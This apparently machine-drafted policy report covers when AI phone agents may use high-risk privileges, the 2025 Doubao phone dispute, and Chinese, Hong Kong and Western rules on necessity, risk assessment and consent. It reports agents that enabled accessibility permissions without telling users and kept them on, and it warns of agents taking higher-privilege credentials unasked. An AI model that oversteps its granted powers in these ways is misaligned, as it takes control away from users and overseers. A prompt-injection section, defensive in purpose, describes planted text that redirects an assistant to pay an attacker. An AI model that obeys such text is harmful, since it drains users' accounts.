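# When AI Agents May Use High-Risk System Privileges: Necessity, Risk Assessment and User Consent

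## What high-risk system privileges are and why agents ask for them

An AI agent is a software system that plans a task and carries it out by operating tools, apps or devices on a person's behalf. *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, a set of slides on agent security by 杨 (2024), quotes a looser definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology: an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to reach its goals. That definition is broad enough to nearly include a thermostat. The agents that have drawn regulators' attention run on large language models, as chatbots do, but they can carry out a request as well as answer it. If you ask for a weekend of theatre and cheap food, an example from Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, a chatbot gives you an itinerary, while an agent would book the tables and buy the tickets.

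The agent provider is the company that offers an agent to users and decides which privileges the agent requests. It is often a different company from the phone's maker and from the companies behind the apps the agent operates.

Phones and computers normally keep programs apart. A weather app can read its own data and, if the user allows it, the location sensor, but it cannot read the balance in a banking app. A high-risk system privilege is a permission that weakens this separation and lets software see or control much more than its own data. Agents ask for such privileges because people give them tasks that involve several apps, and the separation that protects the user also prevents the agent from working across those apps.

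One way to govern these privileges is to let an agent use one only if three conditions hold. The first is business necessity, which means the provider cannot reasonably deliver a function the user wants with a lesser privilege. The second is a risk assessment, in which the provider documents beforehand what could go wrong, how likely and severe it is, and what safeguards reduce the risk. The third is express consent, which the user must give through a clear and deliberate act after learning of the risks. Silence or continued use does not count. Because all three conditions are required, a provider cannot use a privilege the service does not need even if the user agrees, and it must still ask for consent when the need is real.

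Suppose a railway cancels a passenger's evening train, and she asks the assistant on her phone to rebook her and pay any difference in fare. The assistant requests permission to read the screen, simulate taps in the railway's app, read her text messages for a verification code, and make the payment. Each of these permissions also covers things unrelated to the train, including her chats, her bank's codes and every other app she opens.

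In a 第一财经 opinion article, *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), a Wuhan University law scholar argues that asking an agent to buy a high-speed rail ticket authorises it to search, choose a seat, order and pay, but not to look through chats or photo albums. However, operating systems do not grant permissions task by task. Permission to read text messages generally covers the whole inbox, and permission to read the screen covers whatever is on it.

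### The main privileges

An accessibility service is an operating-system feature that lets one program read and operate the screens of others. System makers built it for disabled users. A blind person's screen reader has to identify what every button in every app does, and someone who cannot touch the screen needs software that can press buttons for them. A program with this privilege can receive the text and controls on the screen as structured data, and can then click, scroll or type. Sacks reports that the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with a Chinese media group, examined six phones with AI agents and found that the agents enabled accessibility permissions without notifying users. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones switched the feature off after a task, but others turned it on to hail a taxi and left it on, so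 the privilege lasted longer than the task that justified it. Six phones are too few to establish how common this is across the market.

Screen capture takes a picture of the display for the agent's model to interpret, including anything on the screen that is unrelated to the task. A manager at a Chinese city bank told 中新经纬, in *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026), that capture easily picks up pop-up messages, background notifications and private chats. The images may also leave the phone. According to an industry expert whom Sacks cites, ByteDance's Doubao assistant uploads an image of the screen at each step of a task that involves planning, though its servers do not store the images and the company does not train models on them. The latest version of phone maker Honor's assistant, YOYO, can work through tasks of more than 100 steps, and an agent that uploaded one image per step would send more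 than 100 pictures of the user's screen for one such task.

App developers can partly defend against screen capture by tagging a window as secure, which makes Android's ordinary screenshot function leave it out. The tag protects only windows that have it, so a bank may hide its password keypad but leave its balance page visible.

Simulated input lets an agent act in another app by generating taps, swipes and keystrokes that the app receives as if the user had made them. Android's permission for this is INJECT_EVENTS. 吕 (2026) explains in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* that an app can hold this permission only if it is signed with the phone maker's private system key, so an ordinary download cannot get it. Android grants permissions of this class to a correctly signed app without prompting the user, so any consent screen is one that the provider or phone maker chose to build. An accessibility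 service, by contrast, has a switch in the phone's settings, although the Nanfang findings suggest that an assistant can sometimes turn it on by itself.

INJECT_EVENTS lets an app inject input, while separate permissions let it record the display, according to a developer's blog post, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*. Press accounts often attribute both abilities to INJECT_EVENTS. The difference matters to a user who is happy to let an assistant look at a page but not press anything.

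A program with access to all files can read documents, downloads and photos that other programs saved in shared storage, and can usually change or delete them too. Without that access, it can mostly open only files that it created or that the user selected. An agent may want wide access so that it can search stored material. For example, the consumer version of Doubao's assistant searches a phone's photos, messages and notes (TechNode, *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*, 2026). Laptops often allow broader access by default, because a program running under the user's account can commonly open most of what the user can.

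Access to text messages seems minor compared with these privileges, but banks, railways and many other services text one-time codes to check that the person logging in is the account holder. A program that reads the inbox can supply the code itself. Notification access allows much the same, since it exposes previews from other apps, including codes and chat messages. These privileges overlap. In *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, the journalist 杨 (2026) reports a security researcher's warning that an assistant with control of the screen can see chats, card numbers and verification codes. A passenger who refuses the assistant access to her text messages but lets it read the screen may therefore protect very little, because the code will probably appear at the top of the display.

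Stored logins are saved passwords and sessions in which the user is already signed in. An agent working inside such a session has the user's access to the service without logging in again. According to commentary in 虎嗅's *一个“同意”按钮，装不下 Agent 时代的全部风险* (2026), OpenAI warns users that its ChatGPT agent, when signed in to websites or connected apps, may reach email, files and account settings, and may share files or change settings on their behalf. Authority to pay can work the same way. When 吕 tried the consumer Doubao phone, ordering a car through the ride-hailing service Caocao involved first turning on password-free payment. The assistant could then plan the route, and the user could order from inside Doubao.

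### Three routes into other apps

How many of these privileges an agent needs depends on how it reaches the other apps. The 第一财经 article describes three routes, which providers are developing in parallel.

An application programming interface, or API, is a channel that an app's operator opens for other software. The agent sends a structured request, such as a query for seats tomorrow morning, and gets a structured answer without having to look at the user's screen. The operator decides which requests exist and can make the agent identify itself or cut it off. The drawback for the agent provider is that the operator has to cooperate. Many developers use a shared standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to Sacks in March 2026, the Chinese map service Gaode and the office suite Feishu had adopted it, while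 Meituan, a large app for food delivery and bookings, had not.

Screen operation needs no such cooperation. The user says what they want, the model identifies the text and buttons on the display, and the software taps, swipes and types in the app, checking the screen as it goes. This kind of software is called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent.

On the third route, the user's agent talks to the service's own agent through a common protocol. The passenger's assistant would ask the railway's agent for a new seat, and the railway's agent would make the change in the railway's systems. The assistant would not need control of the phone's screen, but each agent would need a reliable way to find the other, check its identity and establish what its user had authorised. Ao Li, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told 崔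 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, that links between agents from different companies and platforms were still undergoing technical validation in November 2026.

Agents that operate apps through the screen need the broadest privileges because app makers design screens for people, so the agent must be able to capture what is displayed and simulate touch input. With an API, the railway can let an agent rebook a ticket without letting it change the phone number on the account. An agent that operates the screen can press the buttons for both. System-wide capture and input permissions also extend to other apps. Unless the phone maker or the app adds a barrier, only the agent's own software keeps it to its assigned task.

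Agent providers use high-risk system privileges to reach apps whose operators keep their interfaces closed. Sacks notes that many developers hesitate to give agents access because they fear losing data, traffic and advertising revenue. The agent on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones relies mainly on API access granted by 200 leading apps, but Samsung is also developing screen operation as a fallback.

### Prompt injection

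A language model receives the user's request in the same stream of text as the material it reads during a task, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from content. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into a web page, email, document or image. The agent reads them and follows them as though they came from the user.

The 虎嗅 commentary describes how this might look to the user. Someone asks an agent to read an email that contains a line a person would not notice. The agent carries on and shows a box asking whether it may continue. It may be about to open another page, submit a form or forward a file, but the box doesn't show this. The user therefore doesn't know what they are approving, even though the confirmation step has worked as designed.

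In the train example, the attacker might send a text message that looks like a notice from the railway and tells the assistant to pay the fare difference into a different account. The attacker has no access to the phone, but the assistant can already read the screen, tap, collect the bank's verification code and pay. The attacker tries to get the assistant to use those powers on their behalf.

A privilege can therefore be unsafe even when the provider is honest. The older worry about app permissions was that the company behind the app would misuse them, and a company is restrained by its reputation and legal duties. Prompt injection extends that worry to anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, so a stranger could empty a user's account even if the provider keeps every promise it has made about storage and training. Attack success rates vary with the model and its defences, but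 the privilege limits what a successful attack can do. An agent that can only read might leak information if it also has a way to send it out, while one that can tap and type can move money.

Ordinary mistakes also increase the risk. Liu Xingliang, who heads the Chinese internet research institute DCCI, told 中新经纬 that an agent may misunderstand an instruction, pick the wrong button or go wrong when a page changes. Most wrong taps are easy to undo, but a bank transfer or share trade is often impossible to recall in time.

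### The Doubao phone, December 2025

These issues became a public dispute in China on 1 December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the handset maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone with a built-in Doubao assistant. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was available only to developers and industry professionals (Li, Lv and Zheng, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, 2025). An official demonstration video showed the assistant comparing prices across shopping apps and booking restaurants (Caixin, *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch*, 2025). The apps it could operate included Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and Trip.com, none of which belong to ByteDance.

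It could do this because the M153 gave it the INJECT_EVENTS permission and the ability to read the screen. ByteDance provided the agent, but only a phone maker could supply the system signature that the permission requires. One technical expert told Li and colleagues that the assistant had been set up "as if it were part of the operating system".

A few days later, users who had the assistant operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, saw a message about an abnormal login environment, and the app logged them out. WeChat said that it had taken no deliberate action and that its security controls might have been triggered. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. Pandaily, in *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025), then reported blocked logins at several Alibaba apps,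 including Taobao, Idle Fish (a second-hand marketplace) and Damai (a ticket seller). 杨 adds Meituan and the payment app Alipay. Sacks writes that the banks' problem was that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

ByteDance's Doubao team said in response on 3 December that no hacking was involved. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission, but said that the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent, did not make payments or pass identity checks for the user, and did not store screen content in the cloud or use it for training. Even so, the company then withdrew the assistant's control of WeChat. On 5 December, according to China Daily (2025), it announced further limits on the assistant's use of banking, payment and other financial apps, restricted its automated collection of points and rewards, and suspended its use in some competitive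 games. 杨 reports that the assistant stopped operating financial apps altogether the next day.

Screen capture caused a separate dispute. In a video that has since been removed, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. Other videos alleged that the assistant held two powerful permissions, READ_FRAME_BUFFER and CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, that let it record even protected screens such as a bank's keypad. ByteDance denied this on 13 December in a statement that gmt8press carried as *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025) (the title is a machine translation of Doubao's name). The company said that the assistant used the system's normal screenshot function, respected the secure tag and took screenshots only after an instruction from the user. This describes how the assistant behaves but does not settle which permissions it holds, and a later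 update or an attacker who gains control of the software could use a permission that is now unused.

Observers disagreed about what the apps were protecting. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at a forum in Beijing that the phone had taken a bite out of someone else's cake. Zhou Jingping of the security firm Knownsec also saw a contest over who controls the gateway to user data. That explanation fits Taobao and WeChat, which compete with ByteDance for attention and sales, better than it fits the banks, which had little traffic to lose and a duty to protect their customers' money. ByteDance's defence that the user had agreed did not address the banks' problem, because a customer's consent to the assistant does not let the bank tell whether a particular transfer came from the customer, a misreading of the screen or an injected instruction.

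In September 2026, ByteDance released a consumer version with a protocol that lets app developers refuse automated operation. By mid-October, 151 apps had done so, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). The new assistant hands payment back to the user. When 吕 asked it to arrange a holiday journey, it declined to book the tickets, saying that booking involves real-name details, identity cards and payment passwords. It listed the best options in order of travel for the user to copy into a ticketing app.

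## The rules that set the three conditions for agents

Less than two months before the Nubia M153 went on sale, the China Software Industry Association published a standard that covered much of what the banks would later object to. In *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), roughly "security requirements for agent behaviour", the association asked agent providers to leave payments, transfers and password changes to the user. ByteDance did not have to follow it, because industry association standards are voluntary for Chinese companies. Over the next year, three ministries, a national standards committee, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and several industry bodies issued further documents about agents, most of them also voluntary or advisory. Necessity, risk assessment and express consent appear in different documents, some more binding than others. Agent providers' binding duties come mainly from general data-protection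 law.

### The software association's standard, October 2025

The standard covers agents, such as Doubao's assistant, that a device maker or app company supplies on phones, computers or wearables and that work with other companies' apps. Under the main clause on permissions, an agent should request only the minimum permissions its task requires (最小权限), and each permission needs the user's express consent (明示同意). The association therefore set necessity and consent as conditions for every permission, even harmless ones, but no clause requires a provider to assess the risks before it requests a permission.

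Other clauses limit what a user's agreement covers. If an agent needs a new system permission partway through a task, the provider has to inform the user and ask again. Permissions do not carry over by default from one device or account to another. An appendix gives examples of operations that an agent should not perform for the user, such as making payments, trading shares, closing an account, restoring factory settings and unlocking a front door. The list also includes giving consent and signing electronically, so an assistant that can tap any button on the screen should still not tap "agree". Placing an order without paying counts only as sensitive, so the agent must show a reminder and let the user stop it. The rail passenger's assistant could therefore reserve a new seat, but she would have to pay the difference herself.

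Universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, software firms and regional software associations drafted the standard. No major phone maker or app platform took part, although these companies have the most reason to object to it. Under the standard, third-party apps should not demand their own authorization. This supports agent providers in their dispute with the platforms by rejecting dual authorization, the position that an agent needs permission from both the user and the app's operator.

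### The Implementation Opinions, May 2026

On 8 May 2026, three ministries issued the *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning body) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official linked agents' high autonomy and "elevated permissions" to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The regulators thus saw a risk in the privilege itself as well as in the conduct of the company that holds it.

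The ministries want to promote agents as well as restrain them. The same official cited a State Council target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and new-generation devices by 2027. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority areas for using agents, including healthcare, the courts and banking. The ministries describe safety, reliability and trustworthiness as minimum requirements from research through deployment in their basic principles, which the newsletter Sinocism published in translation. They also want developers to build tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. The principles call for clear "red lines" but do not name any privilege that would cross them.

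Much of the detail is left to standards bodies and industry. The ministries support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, but do not list phone assistants. According to 周 (2026), in the newspaper Legal Daily essay *智能体行业自律规则的构建和完善*, the ministries also encourage industry bodies and leading companies to write rules together, and propose a voluntary credit-rating scheme for companies.

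The Opinions are government policy, not legislation. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create administrative penalties, so authorities cannot fine a company merely for departing from the Opinions, though they can fine it for breaking the underlying laws. For serious violations, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

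### The practice guide and the personal information pact, July 2026

On 1 July, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a practice guide on deploying and using agents. The guide is meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents securely and in line with the country's cybersecurity and data laws, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China.

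The guide soon influenced Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), which attached a security checklist to its own guidance on agents. Under that checklist, users should give an agent minimum rights and never operating-system administrator rights. They should also restrict the information and systems it can reach, define high-risk operations in advance, switch on logging, and promptly revoke rights for sensitive actions. The commissioner prepared the checklist "with reference to" the guide, so it is good evidence of the guide's general approach but not of its exact wording.

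The committee seems to have written the checklist for companies that install an agent on their own servers and enthusiasts who install one at home. Warnings against one-click installation scripts from unverified sources make sense for them, but are less useful for an assistant preinstalled on a new phone, where the phone maker and the agent provider have already chosen the privileges. A TC260 practice guide is technical advice that ranks below a national standard, and it creates no penalties of its own.

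On 13 July the Internet Society of China, an industry body, published a self-regulatory pact on personal information protection for agents. The first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Meituan, whose app had blocked the Doubao phone seven months earlier, also signed. Officials from the industry ministry and the market regulator attended the launch, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

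Wei Ran, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, presented the pact's main content at the launch. *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises the pact as requiring companies to control risk at every stage of collecting, storing and processing data. This is much broader than a duty to assess the risk of a particular privilege before using it. None of the three reports quotes a clause on system permissions, so it is unclear from them whether the pact combines necessity, risk assessment and express consent in one rule. The reports also mention no penalty, and the pact commits only the companies that sign it.

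### Hong Kong's guidance, August 2026

The PCPD's guidance concerns the organisations and individuals who use agents, whom Hong Kong law calls data users. They remain responsible for what happens to personal data because an agent is not a legal person. For example, a travel company that lets an agent handle its customers' bookings is still responsible for what the agent does with their data.

The commissioner advises data users to "grant the minimum access rights necessary to complete the tasks at hand". They should test an agent before using it and keep assessing the privacy risks afterwards. The safeguards should reflect the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the possible effect on people and whether the operation is reversible. For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as sending personal data to third parties or changing system settings, a person should make the final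 decision.

Consent has a narrower role in Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, which requires an organisation to get a person's consent before using their data for a new purpose. This differs from a user's consent to give an agent a privilege. If the travel company lets its agent read the staff inbox, the company has consented to that access, but the customers whose messages are in the inbox have not consented to any new use of their data.

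The commissioner also expects less of private individuals, who get the advice on minimum access but not the recommendation on continuous risk assessment. That seems realistic, since the rail passenger can refuse a permission but can hardly test her assistant for prompt injection.

The guidance is for general reference, whereas the ordinance is binding. Breaking one of the ordinance's data protection principles is not in itself an offence, but the commissioner can respond with an enforcement notice. A data user who disobeys the notice commits an offence.

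### The payment pact, August 2026

The Payment and Clearing Association of China published its pact on agent payments on 24 August, under the central bank's guidance. *智能体支付如何防风险？最新自律公约要求KYA和用户清晰授权* (刘, 2026) reports that the pact has 34 articles and took effect immediately. It applies to association members that manage accounts, process transactions or clear payments for agents. It therefore mostly excludes agent providers without a payment licence, though members must control the risks of working with outside developers.

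Members must set limits on what an agent may do, sign an authorisation agreement with the user that makes responsibilities clear, and verify both the user's identity and their intention to pay. They must also manage agents by level of risk, for instance by capping transactions. Banks already have to follow "know your customer" rules, and the association wants its members to explore a matching "know your agent" practice. This addresses the banks' complaint in December 2025 that they could not tell the Doubao assistant's actions from the customer's.

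杜 (2026), in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*, describes three stages of agent payment. In the first, the agent assists while the user pays. In the second, it pays by itself under conditions the user has set, and in the third it pays by itself under broad conditions. If the rail passenger told her assistant to accept any new ticket costing up to 100 yuan more, it would be at the second stage. Before offering second- or third-stage payment to the public, a member must notify the association and evaluate whether the service works, is technically secure and is ethically acceptable. The member must also provide human support, monitoring, emergency procedures and a way to roll the service back. Of all the pacts, this one most clearly requires an assessment before an agent receives a power.

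Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the consultancy Botong, told 杜 that most agent payments are still at the assisted stage, so few services trigger the requirement yet. *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (吴, 2026) adds that members must give consumers an easy way to turn agent payment off. Neither article mentions a penalty for breaking the pact, which 吴 describes as a "flexible" form of self-regulation. But the members need licences to operate and the central bank supervises them, so they have more reason to comply than a software company that has only signed a public pledge.

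### The Wuzhen convention and phone approvals, November 2026

On 4 November, twenty organisations published a convention on agent development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology drafted it with companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Honor, OPPO, Xiaomi and ByteDance's Douyin. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes the convention as a way to carry out the self-regulation task in the May Opinions. The drafters included both phone makers and app operators, and the software association's standard would need both groups to cooperate.

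The convention has eight measures on matters such as trust, interconnection, security and users' rights. On security, the signatories promise to improve "forward-looking" risk assessment, monitoring, control of behaviour and automatic cut-offs to prevent unauthorised operations and privacy leaks, as 崔 reports. They also promise to lower barriers between agents and services in an orderly way through equal negotiation. That wording leaves an operator such as Tencent free to keep refusing to let agents operate the screen in WeChat while it negotiates. The founding signatories say they will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. The convention is not binding, according to *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026), a commentary by the company-data service 天眼查.

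人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reported on 12 November that the industry ministry had recently issued a notice bringing preinstalled agents into the network-access management of devices. Phones need network-access approval before they can connect to China's public networks, so the ministry can hold up a product in a way that no industry body can. How much this limits privileges will depend on what the ministry's reviewers examine. An agent that a user downloads later would need some other check.

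人民网 also reports that on 6 November the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned of agents that find and use higher-privilege credentials on their own, without the user's confirmation. Approval at the point of sale could miss this risk. Such an action leaves no approval record but could delete data. Even if the provider has justified and assessed every privilege it requested, and obtained consent for each, such an agent may still use one that the provider did not request.

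By October, Beijing's city authorities had registered the phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao and planned to supervise agents by type and level of risk, according to 孙 (2026), in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”*. In a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI apps, they acted against 57 apps and 2,337 accounts. Those figures cover AI apps generally and do not show how many cases, if any, involved an agent's system privileges.

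### Where the three conditions come from

The software association's standard, the Hong Kong guidance and the payment pact each contain parts of the three-condition rule. The table compares them with the Wuzhen convention.

| Document | Necessity | Risk assessment | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software association standard, October 2025 | Minimum permissions the task requires | No clause | Express consent to each permission |
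| Hong Kong guidance, August 2026 | Minimum access rights for the task | Testing before use and continuous assessment | Consent to a new use of personal data |
| Payment pact, August 2026 | Limits on what the agent may do | Evaluation before autonomous payments | Authorisation agreement with the user |
| Wuzhen convention, November 2026 | General aim of preventing unauthorised operations | "Forward-looking" risk assessment | General promise to protect users' rights |

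The software association's clause comes closest to the rule because it covers system permissions and requires both necessity and express consent. The payment pact has a counterpart for each condition, but it concerns the power to pay and would not stop an assistant from reading every screen. Its limits on authority are also weaker than a necessity test, because a provider can set clear limits on a power that the service does not need.

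The data-protection laws of mainland China, Hong Kong and the European Union already contain general duties about necessity, security or risk, and consent. Those duties apply to the handling of personal data, while the three-condition rule applies to the privilege. The two usually overlap, because an agent that reads the screen collects data. But an agent that simulates input can tap the wrong button and send money to a stranger without collecting anything new about the user, and a rule about data collection does not address that harm well. A rule about privileges also applies earlier, when the provider requests the privilege, before the agent has read or pressed anything.

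### Guidance in other countries

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in May 2026, the same month as the Chinese Opinions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists privilege first among five groups of agent risks. The others are design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that the agencies believe most organisations already give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control.

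This is close to the Chinese and Hong Kong advice on least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Consent plays a smaller role, mainly because the agencies are writing for governments, infrastructure operators and companies, where the organisation decides what an agent may access and an employee's agreement adds little protection. The guidance is advisory and sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

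Singapore's media and technology regulator published a model governance framework for agents in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong note describes Singapore's approach as bottom-up and China's as top-down, with ministries choosing priority sectors. This contrast fits the May Opinions better than the later Chinese pacts, which companies helped write, though at the ministries' invitation.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide for organisations that use agents to process personal data. It introduces the difficulties agents bring to that processing. The AEPD also enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A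 Spanish company that ignores the guidance risks a fine if its agent breaks the regulation.

### Do voluntary rules have any force?

A company can decline to sign a pact, or sign it, change nothing and face no fine. 周 argues that a company should not count as bound merely because it worked on the same task as a signatory, and that industry rules should specify whom they cover and how companies accept them. The passenger's rebooking may involve one company that supplies the model, another that supplies a plug-in and a third that handles the payment. If only the first has signed, its promise covers only its own part of the work, and a fault in the plug-in could still expose her messages.

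Supporters reply that voluntary rules can shape binding ones. The practice guide offers some support for this, since Hong Kong's commissioner adapted it to a different legal system within about two months. However, the wording only moved from one advisory document to another and did not become law.

Stronger evidence comes from 2014, when China's Supreme People's Court decided an unfair-competition dispute between Tencent and the security company Qihoo 360, whose software interfered with Tencent's QQ messenger. The court treated a self-regulatory pact that the Internet Society of China had issued in 2011 as evidence of the business ethics recognised in the industry. The society also issued the July 2026 pact, and Tencent was among the first to sign it. A court could use the newer pact the same way if that pact contains a clear rule about privileges. General promises to manage risk would give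 a judge much less to apply. This legal route also favours companies, because unfair-competition law mainly protects competitors. A user who agreed to a misleading permission request would usually have to rely on privacy or consumer law.

Binding rules may come by other routes. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Jiang (2026) reported in *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage* that the Cyberspace Administration had already published a draft regulation on apps in January. The draft would require separate consent for sensitive personal information and bar apps from refusing service merely because a user declined to share it. A similar rule for agents would require providers to separate the functions that need a privilege from those that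 can work without it.

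## Deciding whether the service needs the privilege

To separate those functions, a provider needs a test of necessity that someone outside the company could check. Usefulness alone cannot be the standard, because almost any privilege is useful to an agent: wider access means fewer interruptions and failed tasks. The test comes partly from data-protection law and partly from computer security.

### The legal and security basis

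Article 6 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to have a clear and reasonable purpose for handling personal information and to use the method that least affects people's rights. The company may collect only the "smallest scope" of information needed for that purpose (DigiChina's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). These duties are general principles of the law, so they apply even when the user has consented.

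Article 28 adds conditions for sensitive information, which includes financial accounts, health and location tracking. A company may handle it only for a specific purpose, where there is a need, and under strict protection. An agent that reads the whole screen will see this information whenever the user opens a banking or health app. Article 30 requires the company to tell people why it needs their sensitive information, so it has to work out its reasons before it writes the consent screen.

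The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two similar principles. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data only for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Data minimisation requires it to process only the data those purposes need.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied data minimisation to train tickets in January 2025. The French company SNCF Connect made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame", and the association Mousse objected. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), data is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to performing it. SNCF Connect wanted the titles to personalise its messages, but it could have greeted customers in neutral terms.

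The EU fundamental rights agency's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment* also reproduces the court's more general rule that processing is not necessary if the organisation could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. An agent provider might try to stretch those words to rule out lesser privileges, because nearly all of them make the agent somewhat slower. The court's example suggests a practical reading, in which an alternative is effective enough if it still delivers the service. A neutral greeting is less personal than "Madame", but the customer still gets the ticket and the message. A provider that relies on consent instead of a contract avoids the "objectively indispensable" standard but must still minimise the data it processes.

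Computer security has a similar rule, least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised in 1975 to limit the damage when a program fails or an attacker takes it over. The rule therefore covers powers such as tapping and typing, even when they collect no data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts it to agents by requiring the scope of an agent's capabilities to change with its task.

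Organisations rarely limit even ordinary software to the privileges it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. Unused permissions cause no visible trouble, so people rarely remove them, but an agent following an injected instruction can still use them.

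### A procedure for testing necessity

A provider can turn these principles into a procedure to complete before requesting a privilege. The first step is to name the function from the user's point of view, narrowly enough to exclude some privileges. "Help people use their phones" would justify every privilege on the device, whereas "rebook a cancelled train" would not justify reading the photo album. The PCPD's checklist also starts by defining the purpose. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. The regulator also rules out giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

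The provider then breaks the function into operations. To rebook a train, the assistant has to find the cancelled booking, search for later trains, choose a seat, prove that the passenger is the account holder and pay the difference. The AEPD expects organisations to make sure all subtasks are "necessary, only necessary". With the operations listed, the provider can identify any privilege that none of them needs, such as access to the passenger's contacts.

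For each operation, the provider looks for the least powerful method that works. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs entire litigation files or only a risk score for the supplier. Webber also wants organisations to record such judgments and enforce them from the start. An auditor could then check them.

The available methods depend partly on the operating system. An Android app with permission to change contacts can currently reach all of them, so an agent updating one phone number gets access to the whole address book. Google is introducing a system that distinguishes single edits from bulk edits, as Schenck reports in *Android is locking down permissions* (2026). Once phones have it, requesting the broader permission to update one number would fail the test. The provider therefore has to repeat the procedure when the operating system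 changes.

Next, the provider limits each remaining privilege by app, folder, time and task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer limits. A system can check whether the current step requires a particular tool, restrict the recipient or amount of a payment, redact sensitive fields before the model sees them, and stop the agent from passing its full authority to a helper agent. Stanford's guidance for its own community, *Know Your Risks*, recommends restricting searches to particular folders and using access tokens that expire quickly. Some limits depend on the system maker. For example, Apple is planning stricter controls on full-disk access, according to *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* (Pandey, 2026).

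The provider should refuse any remaining privilege that only adds convenience or supplies it with data. This is the hardest part to apply because the provider makes the decision and also wants the data.

### Whose need counts

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, judges necessity from the perspective of a reasonable user, according to JD Supra's *The EDPB's Narrow View of Contractual Necessity*. A company cannot make data necessary by refusing service without it. The contract's terms do not settle whether data is necessary either, according to the board's wording in the National Law Review. Another summary on JD Supra adds that processing that is only useful does not count as necessary, even if the company needs it for its other business purposes.

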